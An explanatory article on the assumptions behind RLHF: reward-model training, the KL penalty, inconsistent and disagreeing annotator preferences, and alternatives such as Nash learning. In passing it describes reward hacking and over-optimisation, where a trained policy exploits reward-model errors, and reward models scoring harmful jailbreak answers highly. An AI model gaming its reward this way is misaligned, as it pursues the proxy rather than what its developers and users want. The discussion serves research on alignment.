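# The assumptions behind RLHF: consistent preferences, reward-model generalisation and the KL penalty

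## How RLHF works and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, but this alone does not make it follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Most people can read two answers and pick the better one, even though nobody has a formula for a good answer. RLHF uses many such choices to learn how to score answers numerically, then trains the model to write answers that score highly.

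OpenAI researchers developed the version of RLHF now in common use over three papers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned a model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to a broad range of written instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, which largely explains why other developers adopted the method.

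RLHF researchers call a language model a *policy*, written $\pi$. For each prompt $x$, it gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. RLHF changes the policy in three stages, and InstructGPT is the standard example.

### The three stages

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which developers measure all later change.

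Next comes the *reward model*. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, in place of next-word probabilities. Training adjusts it to make this loss small across all the pairs:

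$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two responses' scores into a predicted probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. This link between scores and choices is called the Bradley-Terry model. The loss depends only on the gaps, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

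People no longer judge responses in the last stage, reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable, in small steps. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels. The responses can vastly outnumber the human judgements used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million rounds of this process, and their reward model for story style was trained on as few as 5,000 human choices.

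### The objective

Training on the score alone would push the policy towards whichever single response the reward model rates highest, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out. If the reward model overrates some odd response, that is where the policy ends up. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

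In words: draw prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, let the policy answer them, and choose the policy whose answers have the highest average score once $\beta$ points have come off for every unit of divergence from the reference. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

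The KL divergence is the average log ratio of each output's probability after RLHF to its probability before, taken over outputs sampled from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, it is measured in *nats*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one short and one long, and the reference policy writes the short one 90% of the time. Training shifts the policy to writing each half the time. The short response contributes $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)=-0.29$ to the KL divergence and the long one $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)=+0.80$, for a total of 0.51 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.051 points of reward. The long response's probability has risen by 0.4, so the shift increases the penalised reward if the long response scores at least 0.13 points above the short one. On the logistic scale, that gap corresponds to labellers preferring the long response about 53% of the time. With a penalty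 this size, a very slight preference in the labels can therefore change the policy's behaviour considerably.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions can change the answer completely:

| Trained policy | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, used in RLHF | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half short, half long | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats |
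| Always long | 2.30 nats | infinite |
| Always short | 0.11 nats | infinite |

RLHF uses the direction in the middle column, which Lambert calls the reverse KL in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One reason is that developers can estimate it from responses the policy is already generating. The other is that it heavily penalises the policy for giving probability to outputs to which the reference gave little, and reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar outputs. The drawback, shown in the bottom row, is that a policy can completely stop doing something the reference did one time in ten and incur a penalty of only a tenth of a nat.

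In practice, the training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled responses instead of summing over all possible ones. For each sample, it computes $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ and subtracts $\beta$ times that from the score. The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time), so Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty token by token.

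A fixed $\beta$ does not determine how far the policy diverges from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a target. One target was 8 nats, which means that a typical response from the trained policy was about $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ times as probable as under the reference policy.

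### Three claims that the method rests on

The *proxy reward* $r$ is the learned score that training optimises, and the *gold reward* $r^*$ is the quality that score stands in for. RLHF works as intended if three things are true.

1. **Consistent preference.** For each prompt there is one number per response, $r^*(x,y)$, such that any labeller's chance of choosing one response over another, on any day, depends only on the gap between their numbers, and a higher number means a better response.
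2. **Generalisation.** On the responses that the optimised policy writes, and not merely on those in the comparison data, the learned score $r$ still tracks $r^*$.
3. **Protection by proximity.** Some amount of KL divergence is large enough for useful learning and yet small enough that no policy within it can raise average proxy reward while lowering average gold reward.

Raheja and Pochhi list versions of the first two assumptions, consistent preferences and reward-model generalisation, as the approximations built into RLHF. The method converts pairwise choices into scores for single responses, and it relies on a reward model trained on finite data to judge responses from outside that data. The consistency assumption has a long history. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the premise that all preferences can be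 quantified through Bentham's utilitarianism and Ramsey's work on probability. They also observe that reinforcement learning came from control engineering, where a reward is a stable function of the situation, unlike human preferences, which drift.

The original papers give the proximity claim as a reason for the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted outputs that resemble the reward model's training data. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to counter over-optimisation, where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. The penalty also preserves variety in the outputs. In the story-style experiments, it was the only thing keeping the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

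The KL penalty guards against the reward model's failures to generalise, but it can only help if the reward model generalises a little. The learned score must be roughly right close to the reference policy, and its errors must grow with KL divergence, which is what the penalty measures. The penalty does little to stop the policy from exploiting an error within a nat or two of the reference policy. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh data 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, but it made no real difference for story style. For InstructGPT, most comparisons still used outputs from the supervised models, with some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

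The assumptions about reward-model generalisation and the KL penalty also depend on consistent preferences. Without a stable $r^*$, there is no fact about whether the reward model has erred, and nobody can say whether the changes the KL penalty still allows improve the policy. The penalty's strength depends on the scale of the scores. If every score is doubled, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy half as much. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to unit variance for this sort of reason.

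### RLHF and the penalty in current training

By 2026 RLHF is used alongside other training methods. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), keeps the same pipeline but takes preferences from a pre-trained AI system instead of people. Another method drops the learned reward model wherever a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1-Zero, using rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports in a case study of the project that the developers chose these rewards because they had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking (gaining reward through behaviour the designers did not want) in large-scale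 training.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) merges reasoning, tool use and human alignment into a single reinforcement learning stage. Rules supply the reward for reasoning and tool use. For general requests, a generative reward model writes out an assessment of each response and grades it against a rubric specific to the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional single-number reward model. The policy itself grades responses against rubrics, with a small set of human annotations, and training improves its judging along with its answers. This removes the model fitted to thousands of comparisons, but the method still assumes generalisation, because a learned judge must be right about outputs that nobody has checked.

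Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include a KL penalty against a reference policy. Reports on training with checkable rewards are more divided. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. It also corrects the formula for estimating the KL divergence. The earlier formula could put very large weights on tokens with a much lower probability under the trained policy than under the reference policy, which added noise to the updates and degraded the samples. Some problems that developers attributed to the penalty may therefore have come from estimating it poorly.

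*Olmo 3* (2025) removes the KL penalty, calls this common practice, and reports that removal led to neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. The rewards it describes come from verifiers, in mathematics and other domains, so the finding transfers poorly to a reward model fitted to human comparisons, which has more errors for the policy to exploit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with $\beta$ at zero, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. However, algorithms of this family usually clip each update so that the policy cannot move far from its immediately preceding version, though many small updates can still add up to a large change. Lambert also describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to settle on solutions close in KL to the starting model, even without an explicit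 penalty.

Two smaller projects tested removing the KL penalty and kept it. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), an ablation study of training recipes, the penalty was not critical to average benchmark scores, though such averages would reveal little about rare behaviour. The developers kept it for stability in larger runs. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, using rewards that can verify only part of what makes an action correct. In this setting, removing the penalty sharply reduced the variety of the policy's outputs. Offline test scores also predicted success on live tasks better for models trained with the penalty than for those trained without it.

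## What a consistent preference would have to be

### What the Bradley-Terry model demands

What the Bradley-Terry model demands is easier to see in odds than in percentages. A 73% preference means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is the score gap, 1. For three responses A, B and C, the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so the log odds must add up in the same way:

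$$\log\frac{P(A\succ C)}{P(C\succ A)}=\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}+\log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if labellers pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must pick A over C at odds of 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, which is 88% of the time. A result of 75% would contradict the model, even though the order A, B, C would still hold. For nine responses, the model has only eight independent score gaps to match 36 percentages, one for each pair.

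*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that produces the logistic curve. It assumes that every response has a single fixed value, that each annotator misjudges that value by some personal error and picks whichever response seems better, and that the difference between any two errors follows a logistic distribution. If the errors are Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model. The two models differ much only for strong preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A beats C 88% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 89% under Thurstone. If both rates are 95%, C beats A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 2,000 under Thurstone. The choice of curve therefore matters much less than the assumption that each response has one fixed value.

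In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the usual justification for that assumption to a theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. They proved that anyone who can compare all options, has transitive preferences, and meets two further conditions on gambles (continuity and independence) acts as if maximising a single utility function. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. The theorem also concerns one person's preferences, whereas a reward model pools the choices of many people.

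### Four kinds of inconsistency

People who call preference data "noisy" or "inconsistent" may mean any of four things, and these have different consequences for the reward model.

| | What happens | Example | Can one score per response still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The same person answers the same question differently | Two summaries are nearly as good as each other, and the labeller's pick varies | Yes, if the error rate depends only on the score gap |
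| Intransitivity | One person's choices form a circle | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | No |
| Disagreement | Each person is consistent, but people differ | Doctors want the technical answer and patients the plain one | For each person, but not for everyone at once |
| Context dependence | The choice turns on something besides the prompt and the response | A medium-length answer looks thorough beside a short one and thin beside a long one | Only while the context stays the same |

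The Bradley-Terry model needs noise in the labels to measure how far apart two responses are in reward. If every labeller always picked response A over response B, the data would show which was preferred but not by how much, and the fitted gap would grow without limit. Noise is a problem when its size varies from pair to pair for reasons other than the reward gap, for instance because some pairs are harder to judge.

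The labelling interface is part of the context. Lambert contrasts the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which forced labellers to favour one side, with the Chatbot Arena website, which let them declare a tie. The same people would produce different data under the two designs. An interface can also hide intransitive preferences. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses from best to worst, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so each ranking would look transitive even if the contractors' pairwise choices would have formed a cycle.

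### A cycle among three annotators

Disagreement between people can produce a cycle even when every individual is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

- Ann: A, then B, then C
- Ben: B, then C, then A
- Cara: C, then A, then B

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A, so every pair splits two to one. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply: if A is favored over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, then A should be favored over C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. But only Ann prefers A to C, so A wins that comparison 33% of the time.

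The best-fitting scores follow from a property of the Bradley-Terry loss. Setting its slope to zero gives one equation for each response $a$, if labellers compare all pairs equally often:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for $a$, summed over its opponents, and the right side is the observed sum. Response A wins 2/3 of the time against B and 1/3 against C, for a total of 1, and the totals for B and C are also 1. Equal scores predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for each response, so they satisfy all three equations. The loss is convex, so no other set of score gaps fits as well. The fitted reward is the same as if all three annotators had found the responses equally good.

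One person's preferences can form the same cycle if Ann, Ben and Cara stand for three criteria, such as accuracy, brevity and tone, and the labeller picks whichever response wins on two of the three. Raheja and Pochhi explain individual cycles in a similar way, saying that different attributes decide different comparisons.

Equal scores are also unstable. Suppose 34% of a large population ranks like Ann and 33% each like Ben and Cara. A's total rises to 1.01, B's stays at 1.00 and C's drops to 0.99. A policy that maximises this reward without a KL penalty always writes A. If one percentage point of the population moves from Ann's group to Ben's, the reward-maximising policy switches to always writing B.

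### Hidden context and vote-counting

When people disagree, a pooled reward ranks responses by how often they win on average. This follows from the equation above, because a response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, and at the best fit the predicted win totals equal the real ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* and point out that this way of ranking is a well-known voting rule, the Borda count. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was.

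In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are high-income and lose 1 unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per customer on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without the grant, so the fitted reward for that answer is 1.4 points higher.

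When people sometimes choose the response they value less, those with strong preferences do so less often and therefore carry more weight, but only up to a limit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a case in which everyone values one response at 0.5. Another response is valued at 1 by 90% of people and at −10 by the remaining 10%, who find it offensive. The average value is 0.5 for the first response and −0.1 for the second. The majority picks the offensive response 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the offensive response wins 56% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. Lowering the minority's value from −10 to −1,000 would make almost no difference, because they already reject that response almost every time.

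Vote-counting also makes the ranking of two responses depend on a third. In another example from the same paper, half the population values responses 1 and 2 at 6 and 1, and the other half values them at 3 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins the direct comparison. Suppose a third response is added that everyone values at 2 and nobody likes best. Response 1 beats it 86% of the time and response 2 only 63%, because half the population slightly prefers the third response to response 2. Response 1 now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of responses 1 and 2 has changed. A pooled reward therefore depends partly on which other responses were in the comparison data.

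Pooling is harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility (the average value to people) if individual differences behave like independent random errors with the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case breaks this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content. Average utility is not always a better target than the Borda count, which gives less weight to extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. But annotators can gain influence under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, a weakness known from voting theory.

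Hidden context can also come from the labelling instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 4% and the combined model on 25%. They then trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the range, which penalises responses on which the two kinds of judgement diverge. One version scored the harmful answer higher on only 13% of the prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against the combined model's 68%. Without ranking by the low end, the same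 version did worse than the combined model on jailbreaks, at 32%.

### What anonymous pairs cannot reveal

Developers could correct for disagreement if they could tell from the data which kinds of annotator exist and how common each kind is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that pairwise choices from anonymous annotators are not enough to work this out, even with infinitely many annotators. Suppose half of them like formal answers and the other half dislike them exactly as much. If one half picks the first response of a pair with probability $p$, the other half picks it with probability $1-p$, so the average is 50% for every pair, just as it would be if the annotators had no preferences.

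They also show that asking each annotator to choose among three responses can fix this. Suppose half the population scores a formal answer at 3, a neutral one at 0 and a casual one at −3, while the other half scores them at −3, 0 and 3. Each half picks its favourite 95% of the time. The formal and casual answers each receive nearly 48% of all choices and the neutral one under 5%, whereas an indifferent population would choose each a third of the time. The general result assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the responses vary enough along those features.

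Opposed camps are not the only possible explanation of an even split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three, along with the extra questions that tell them apart:

| Cause of a 50/50 split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People say "no preference" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 50% | 50% | never |
| Two lasting camps | 50% | never | never |
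| Ties that the interface forces into a choice | 50% | 50% | always |

Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response. Developers can average out noise, personalise for lasting camps, and ask for more information or abstain when there is no preference. Ordinary RLHF data only show whether different people agree with each other, and the three causes look identical in that comparison. Asking the same person twice is a test that assumes the second answer is independent of the first, apart from the person's lasting opinion. If a labeller simply remembers the first answer and repeats it, noise would look like a lasting opinion.

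Response times may also provide information about preferences, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together determine the population's average preference, though choices alone do not. The proof assumes that all labellers wait for the same amount of evidence before deciding, but real labellers may well differ in how much they need.

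### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility these gaps in the data can cost. They let each person value every response between 0 and 1 and choose between values $u$ and $v$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u-v))$, where $\kappa$ sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

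$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

however many users there are. This is 1.08 for $\kappa=1$, 2.5 for $\kappa=5$ and 5.0 for $\kappa=10$. More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because a person who nearly always picks the better response reveals little about how much better it is.

The proof uses a population like this one, with $\kappa=5$. For 20% of users, one special response has utility 1 and every other response has utility 0. For the remaining 80%, the special response has utility 0 and every other response has utility 0.1. The minority picks the special response over any other 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so it wins 50% of comparisons overall. Every other pair of responses also splits evenly. The special response therefore doesn't stand out in the data, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others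 is 0.08.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL constraint, its guaranteed distortion is at least roughly twice the minimum when $\kappa$ is large. With a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, one response dominates the comparison data but has almost no probability under the reference policy. No set of scores fits all the pairs, so the fitted scores are more accurate on pairs that include the dominant response and put two rarer responses in the wrong order. The KL budget then keeps the policy away from the dominant response, so it has to choose between the two misordered ones.

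These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison data very different from the reference policy's outputs. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from its supervised models, so it was probably closer to the matched case, for which Gölz and colleagues have only the milder lower bound. Distortion was mild in an experiment in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and measured the result with held-out ratings. Nash learning, a method with the lowest possible worst-case distortion, had an average distortion of 1.28 for its worst-served group. A method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08, but it requires knowing which groups each user belongs to.

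### Dropping the single score

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts how often people choose one over the other. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, then look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and no rival beats it more than half the time. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it writes each response a third of the time. If Ann's group grows to 34% and the others are 33% each, the proportions become 34% A, 32% B and 34% C, whereas reward maximisation would produce only A. A preference model can represent cycles. Ideally it also depends less on which responses were in the training data, because its prediction for a pair does not involve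 any third response. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the minimum distortion with or without a KL constraint.

However, the Nash policy does not account for how strongly people feel. When there are only two responses and no penalty, it always produces the one that wins more than half of the comparisons, so it would produce the offensive response that won 56%, just as RLHF would. When preferences form a cycle, the answer each user receives also depends on chance.

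Training is also harder because the policy has to improve against a changing opponent. Munos and colleagues train it against a blend of its current version and the reference policy. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, the policy trained against their best blend won about 60% of comparisons with an RLHF baseline, while the one trained by plain self-play won 49%. They caution that the comparison is not fair because the two approaches rely on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in simple self-play and adds a stabilising step.

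Preference models that read two responses together also need more computation. Scoring ten responses with a reward model takes ten evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 45, and the result can depend on which response the model reads first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a plane, and the log odds between two responses depend on their distances from the centre and the angle between them. Three points spaced evenly around a circle reproduce the cycle exactly, and points on a straight line that misses the centre reproduce Bradley-Terry. On datasets of cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward did no better than guessing. The model still predicts the pooled choices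 of a population, so it does not recover hidden context. Developers must also decide what to optimise when no response is best, which again requires the Nash objective or something like it.

### Keeping the score and asking less of it

Sun and colleagues defend the single score, arguing that it only has to rank responses correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would do this, and the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to learn one. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response wins, and compare this with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models and two datasets. The classifiers were effective and allow more freedom in the choice of model.

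This answers the objection that real choice probabilities do not follow a logistic curve. The answer is fully convincing for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so the spacing between scores matters too. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always writes the middle one does as well as a policy that writes the best and worst equally often. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the second policy's average is five times the first's. The defence also assumes that there is a right order to learn. A cycle of preferences has no such order, and in the Pell Grant case the majority's order differs from the order by average benefit.

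Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the single score but replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the score puts the two responses in the right order. They prove that under mild assumptions the result ranks responses by the population's average utility. In simulations with a panel of artificial personas, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8%. The method is easy to adopt because it needs no record of who made each choice and changes nothing else in the pipeline. But the guarantee depends on those assumptions about how people differ, which have to rule out populations like the one with the offensive response. This is because a 56% majority there is indistinguishable from a 56% majority in a population where everyone mildly prefers the same answer.

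## Whether annotators' judgements are stable and sound

The methods above combine people's choices in different ways, but they all treat each choice as expressing a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many labels don't express a preference. They want developers to check whether a label does before deciding how to pool it with others.

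### Answers without opinions

Their argument starts from sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to be answering at random. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People with no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

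The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People often have some basis for a preference but work it out only when asked, using whatever considerations stand out at that moment. As a result, someone may choose A over B yet rate B higher when scoring each separately. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

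Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to define four kinds of annotation, on a scale from no signal to a strong signal. The examples are pairs or triples of scores that one person gave to the same response.

| Kind | What the annotator does | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
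| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the response or the task | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

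Non-attitudes distort a reward model when they are mixed with real preferences. Where nobody has a view, the choices split evenly and the fitted gap is correctly zero. But suppose 95% of people with a view prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, which is a gap of 2.9 points. If half of all labels come from people choosing at random, the refusal wins only 72.5% of comparisons and the fitted gap falls to 1.0. The refusal still ranks first, but its advantage is a third of what it should be, so other features that raise the reward can outweigh it more easily.

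Constructed preferences are harder to classify. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts arguably has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model is designed to represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. The argument fails when the choice depends on wording or presentation order, because the reward model then learns to score those features.

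### Asking the same person about similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two existing datasets to find out how common such answers are. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

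By this measure, the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar-prompt pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%. Much of this conflict probably has a more ordinary explanation than unstable judgements, which would be a serious problem for RLHF at these rates.

In PRISM, two scores for the same prompt often belong to different responses, because each opening prompt went to up to four models and the participant scored every answer. The scores may therefore differ because one answer was better. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across the dataset, participants scored the responses they chose about 28 points above those they rejected, nearly twice the 15-point threshold.

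A robustness check by Ghafouri and colleagues supports this explanation. Across tens of thousands of PRISM pairs, 54% to 55% conflict, whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If annotators were reacting erratically to wording, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. One would expect a flat rate if most of the conflict comes from differences between the answers. The 56.4% median probably comes from this large pool, since only 136 (20%) of the 683 near-duplicate pairs in the main analysis conflict.

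Of those 136 pairs, only 65 had the same response both times, and 44 had the same prompt, response and model. The scores in these 44 pairs differ by 35 points on average, which is good evidence that people sometimes score identical text very differently. The analysis leaves out identical pairs that received similar scores, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Some of the 44 pairs may also have been scored on the same occasion. In turns after the first, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model before choosing one, and a short message can easily get the same reply twice. Someone who gives two identical replies 100 and 50 may just be picking one to continue with.

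Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar content as non-attitudes. This result is partly circular, because the classification rule depends on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

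The PluriHarms headline figure counts some correct distinctions as conflicts. It rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is meant to be more harmful. In one of these four, both prompts ask for a description of children tormenting a cat, but the second also asks for the cat's injuries and decline. The detailed analysis rightly counts scoring the worse prompt more than 15 points higher as consistent, but the headline figure counts the same gap as a conflict. About 106 of the 240 conflicting pairs of ratings are therefore cases where the annotator noticed a real difference. Such cases are likely because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same seed.

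The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they test stability better. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps that large occurred for 5% of annotators on two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% on reverse-engineering software and 24% on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

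Even this pair is not perfectly equivalent. The first prompt is about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second is about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader without technical knowledge could reasonably find the first more alarming. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The data support the claim that wording sometimes changes harm judgements a great deal, mostly on technical or contested requests. This is a more modest claim than the headline figures suggest.

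Both datasets also use scores, whereas reward models usually train on comparisons. PRISM participants moved a slider without seeing the number, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to each person's ratings. Suppose someone scores two responses 60 and 80 one day, and 40 and 60 the next. Both scores fell by 20 points, which counts as two inconsistencies, but the person still prefers the second response.

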